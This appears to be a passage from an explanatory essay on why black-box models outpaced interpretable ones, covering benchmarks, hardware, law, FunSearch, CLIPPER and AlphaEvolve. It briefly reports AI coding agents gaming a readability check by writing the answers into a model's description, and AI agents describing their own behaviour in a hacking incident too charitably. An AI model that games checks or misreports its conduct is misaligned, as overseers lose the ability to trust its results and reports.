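The concept module's share of the computation should shrink with scale, because its library stays fixed while the network around it grows. Guide Labs expects the module to make up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model. Its effect on how well the rest of the network learns is less certain. The paired runs show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale, but they are comparable over only a tenfold range of compute, and the weak small models bias the result toward showing no growth. A small, roughly constant penalty is plausible for this kind of module, but the experiments have not established it.

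OpenAI gives the factor for weight-sparse models only as a range of 100 to 1,000, so nobody knows whether it would grow. These models are difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, which suggests that readability becomes harder to keep as capability rises. Wider networks improve both readability and capability, but they take more compute.

Steerling-8B, the largest model in either set of experiments, used about an eighth of the compute that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The matched comparison stops at 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1/760 of the compute used for Steerling-8B. The most useful next experiment would be to train the same 8-billion-parameter network on the same text without the module. A company could afford to do this, since Steerling-8B's main training run took 320 chips about 21 days.

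## Research practice and incentives

Some explanations for the lead of black-box models focus on what researchers reward, what their tools make easy and what is profitable. If these factors matter a lot, interpretable methods may have fallen further behind than they had to.

### The freedom-of-design argument

A black-box developer can improve a model by changing something, training the model, testing it on held-out data, and keeping the change if the score rises. She doesn't need to know why the change helped. A white-box developer follows the same steps but must also check that people can still read the model, so he rejects some changes that raise the score. A computer can run the accuracy tests overnight, but the readability check takes human judgement.

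Suppose a black-box developer and a white-box developer each try 100 changes, ten of which cut the error by 2% each. The black-box developer keeps all ten and ends up with 18% less error. If only three of the ten leave the model readable, the white-box developer keeps those three and ends up with 6% less error, and may also have spent an hour judging each change.

Those numbers are invented, and the real evidence is mostly indirect. The history of language models fits the argument, since none of the main changes behind their progress made them easier to read. Stockfish counts against a strong version of it. Its volunteers tested proposed changes automatically by playing games. *Constructability*, a 2024 proposal by Segerie and Gédéon, reports that the program's rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Automatic testing worked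 even though the code was readable, although a neural network later did better still.

*White-Box Techniques* suggests speeding up the white-box developer's work by including comprehensibility in the score that a search program maximises. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Agentic-imodels*. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote a model for tabular data and tested each version on 65 data sets. The readability score measured how well a language model, given only the fitted model's printed description, could answer questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input.

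Nine runs produced 467 models. One of them, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as the pretrained network TabPFN-2.5, with an average rank of 0.19 against 0.16, where lower is better. On 157 questions the agents had not seen, the language model answered 71% correctly for HingeEBM and 17% for TabPFN-2.5. A developer can therefore improve accuracy and readability together when readability is easy to check.

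But the check was easy to game, and some agents wrote the answers to the original questions into the printed description. HingeEBM prints a simple equation but predicts with a more precise calculation, so the equation is an explanation added afterwards. Singh and colleagues also did not test whether people could read the models. The experiment therefore supports the argument's main assumption, that judging readability is hard to automate, even though it shows that readable models can be improved.

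### Benchmarks and shared code

Trying changes and keeping those that improve results works best when everyone uses the same score. Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that machine learning advanced so fast because researchers shared data, shared code that others could rerun, and held contests with public rankings. Together, these practices create what he calls "frictionless reproducibility", which lets a researcher rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, alter it and submit the result. Progress slows if one of the practices is missing. In the Netflix Prize, for example, teams shared a data set and a score but generally not their code, so they could not build directly on each other's work.

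Contests that rank machine-learning systems began in the mid-1980s. The American defence department funded many of them, and they improved speech and face recognition long before deep learning. Their rankings usually record only accuracy, so a team gets no credit for a readable model and can move up by giving up readability for an extra tenth of a point.

Donoho thinks deep learning won partly by accident. He writes that other designs, "more mathematically coherent and explainable", could have matched AlexNet's result in the 2012 ImageNet competition. If someone had entered one, it might have attracted the billions that companies then spent on deep learning, and improved in the same way.

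This is possible but hard to test. Matching a 2012 result with hindsight doesn't show that a design would have kept improving with more data and compute. A design that mathematicians can explain may also be too large for anyone to trace how it gets from a photograph to a label. Open sharing also can't account for all the recent progress, because the leading AI companies now keep much of their code and data secret, though they built on tools and ideas that others had shared.

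### Software that suits networks

Automatic differentiation programs, such as PyTorch, calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They split the model into simple operations with known rates of change, then multiply these rates, working backwards from the loss. Suppose a model multiplies the input 3 by the parameter 2 and predicts 6, when the right answer is 5. The loss, here the squared error, rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 per unit of the prediction, and the prediction rises by 3 per unit of the parameter. The loss therefore rises at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6 per unit of the parameter, so training should lower the parameter.

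Automatic differentiation software computes gradients for any chain of smooth operations, so a developer can invent a new kind of layer and train it the same day without deriving any mathematics. This doesn't work for a list of rules, which isn't smooth. CORELS, the program that found the short rules for predicting re-arrest, needed its own theorems to rule out most of the possible lists, a custom library for fast bit operations, and specialised data structures. Someone who wants a different kind of readable model may have to do much of that work again. Generalised additive models are a partial exception, since a small neural network can learn each of their curves.

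Rudin writes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that the standard toolkits offer few useful interfaces for interpretable models. This software probably constrains model design more than hardware does, because it makes a new network easier to try than a new kind of interpretable model.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Its main example is neural networks, which lost out to other approaches for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but training a network means multiplying large blocks of numbers, and ordinary processors lost too much time moving those numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, were much better at this work. In 2012 a Google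 team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery may now favour neural networks. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies design chips for methods that already have a market. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built to multiply blocks of numbers. Weight-sparse transformers are also poorly suited to these chips.

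A common reply is that opaque models won before anyone built hardware for them. The dates support this only in part.

| Period | Hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Ordinary processors, and special machines mostly for logic programming | Hand-written rules dominated AI, then began to lose ground |
| 1990s to 2001 | Ordinary processors | Networks read bank cheques, and random forests beat single decision trees |
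| 2004 to 2012 | Graphics chips built for games | Networks took the lead in speech and image recognition |
| From 2015 | Chips built for neural networks | AlphaGo, transformers and large language models |

Favourable hardware does not fully explain why black-box models outpaced interpretable ones. The best evidence is random forests, which beat readable trees on hardware that favoured neither. Rule-based AI also had special machines in the 1980s and still lost its lead. But hardware did help neural networks, since AlexNet depended on chips that happened to suit it.

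The 1980s machines ran rules that people had written, so they provide little evidence of how much modern programs that learn readable models from data could gain from better hardware. The gain might be small, because the simplest exact search for a decision tree takes about twice as long with each added feature. A chip 1,000 times as fast would allow only about ten more features. A network developer can use the same speed-up to train a larger model on more data, with a fairly predictable gain. Better algorithms have helped readable models more than faster chips could, but developing them takes researchers' time. Lack of investment has probably widened the gap between readable models and networks, but it doesn't explain how the gap began.

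### Profit and the law

Rudin gives a commercial reason for using black boxes. The CORELS rules predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, but no company could charge a court each time it used a few free rules. She also argues that a company can profit from a secret model without suffering from its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people reported ash on their cars.

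This helps explain what courts and hospitals buy, but not why neural networks won at ImageNet, where a university team entered the winning program and published its design. COMPAS also seems unreadable only because it is secret.

Legal rules, by contrast, encourage transparency, though they usually call for explanations rather than readable models. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A points-based score provides these directly. A lender with a black box can produce reasons with an explanation method, but these may not be the factors that determined the model's output. The European Union's data protection law has a similar weakness. Rudin notes that it is unclear whether the explanation it requires must be accurate or complete.

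American medical law gives readable models a more definite advantage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. A points-based score can easily meet this condition. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, but the regulator has authorised hundreds of AI devices, mostly for reading images, after reviewing their safety and effectiveness.

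The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit scoring, to have human oversight and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It does not ban black boxes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

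Rudin has proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule would be easier to enforce and would produce comparisons on real decisions, which benchmarks mostly lack.

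### The cost of expert knowledge

Building knowledge into a system by hand is slow partly because experts cannot state everything they know. Segerie and Gédéon cite an experiment in which researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for the movements of a backflip, and the robot learned a rather inelegant flip. It did better when people instead gave about 900 judgements of its attempts. People could recognise a good backflip without being able to write down fully what made it good.

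Language models now supply some of this knowledge. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes a program called CLIPPER. CLIPPER shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, written as a short piece of code. It then tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and repeats. The result is a short list of weighted rules that runs without the language model.

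With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's rules got 22.5% of cases wrong on average across seven tabular data sets, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule search that also saw 100 examples at a time. The gap was wider on short texts such as reviews and possible spam. With 750 examples, CLIPPER got 16.4% wrong and the conventional search got 26.0% wrong, even though the conventional search could use all the examples at once. A CLIPPER run cost about four cents. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rose by about a percentage point, so it had been using what the language model knew about things like age and income.

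A conventional search that could use all the data still beat CLIPPER on the tables with 2,000 examples. The comparisons are with other rule learners and similar methods, so they do not show how far such rules could close the gap to the best black boxes.

Some of the experts' work has shifted to guiding automated systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on experts who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. They spent many months looking for the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would direct it towards valid solutions.

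### A program that people could learn from

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, is the best-documented case of an opaque model producing something that people could read and use. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The aim is to choose as many lists of *n* numbers as possible, with each number 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position.

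With *n* = 2, there are nine lists, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a valid set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). Four is the maximum for *n* = 2, but mathematicians know the maximum only up to *n* = 6. With *n* = 8, there are 6,561 lists and far too many combinations to check.

The researchers wrote a short program that builds a set by adding one list at a time, always taking the valid list with the highest priority. FunSearch searched for the formula that sets the priority. It gave a language model two of the best formulas so far and asked for a better one, then ran the program with the new formula and stored the formula with its score, the number of lists in the resulting set. It repeated this about a million times. In four of 140 attempts at *n* = 8, it found a set of 512 lists, compared with the previous record of 496.

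Reading the code mattered most in a related problem, finding a lower limit on how fast the largest sets grow as *n* increases. Each extra position multiplies the size of the largest set by roughly a constant, which mathematicians had proved was at least 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised this limit to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated its 12 positions as four groups of three, and confirmed that its solution had a symmetry within each group. They restricted FunSearch to solutions with this kind of symmetry, which made larger problems manageable. This raised the limit to 2.2202, with more than four fifths of the total improvement coming after people had read the program.

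FunSearch also found a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch's rule does so only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise tends to leave a larger space that a later item can use. In a simulation with 100,000 items, the usual rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

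Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, the score shows small improvements, and people can supply the outline of the program. Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, don't meet these conditions.

### Does a readable product count as a white-box method?

A bin-packing rule that a person can read and check is a white-box model, even if a black box wrote it. The user doesn't have to trust the language model, because the rule runs without it. Kumar and colleagues mention safety researchers at METR who, while investigating a hacking incident involving AI agents, worked with AI to write simple text patterns for classifying the agents' messages. They had reason not to let an AI judge the messages directly, because AI agents had tended to describe the behaviour too charitably.

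People disagree about how readable such products are. Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve wrote a simple, human-readable rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres, and that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Beyer (2026) says the commercial version, which Google released to all its cloud customers in July, also returns human-readable code. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, calls the scheduling result a "black-box" improvement and makes the same criticism of AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices, a set of numbers that nobody can explain.

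People disagree partly about whether "readable" means being able to follow a rule or knowing why it works. An engineer can follow a scheduling rule without knowing why it beats the alternatives. The program people read may also be one that searches for a solution, rather than the solution itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve mostly writes programs of this kind in mathematics. Reading one shows how AlphaEvolve found the answer, but not necessarily why the answer is good.

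Machine-checked proofs separate checking from understanding even more clearly. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies every step. A mathematician who confirms that the theorem is stated correctly can rely on the proof without following it. Understanding it took further work, but Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

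#### Plainly coded AGI

Segerie and Gédéon want to extend this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or at least to a collection of capable specialised systems. Language models would write ordinary code in small steps, and people and other models would review and test each step before adding it. The two researchers say this is compatible with Sutton's essay, which they read as requiring compute and search but not deep learning. They accept that the plan depends entirely on whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks, can match large networks at tasks such as Go or language.

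A prototype recognised one kind of flower by combining small networks for petals, leaves and other parts. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50% and a single small network scored 92%. Besides the small networks, it used a large pretrained model to divide the pictures into pieces, so it was not really plain code. The researchers also had to sort the pieces by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

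One commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's post cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent, and argued that guarding fully against such code would mean guarding against every bug. Another wanted a demonstration with text instead of pictures. A third thought AI companies already planned to use a contained AI to help make later systems safe. Segerie and Gédéon replied that their plan differs because it builds a system from many separate parts that people can inspect.

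AI models have become far better at writing code since 2024, but the strongest AI systems are still neural networks. Stockfish, one of the proposal's main examples, has deleted its handwritten evaluation function. Even if the plan worked, people could inspect any part of the resulting system, but nobody could follow all of it. According to the proposal, everything a person learns in 20 years, at one concept a minute, might fit into 100 million lines of code. Reading that much code at one line a second, without a break, would take more than three years.
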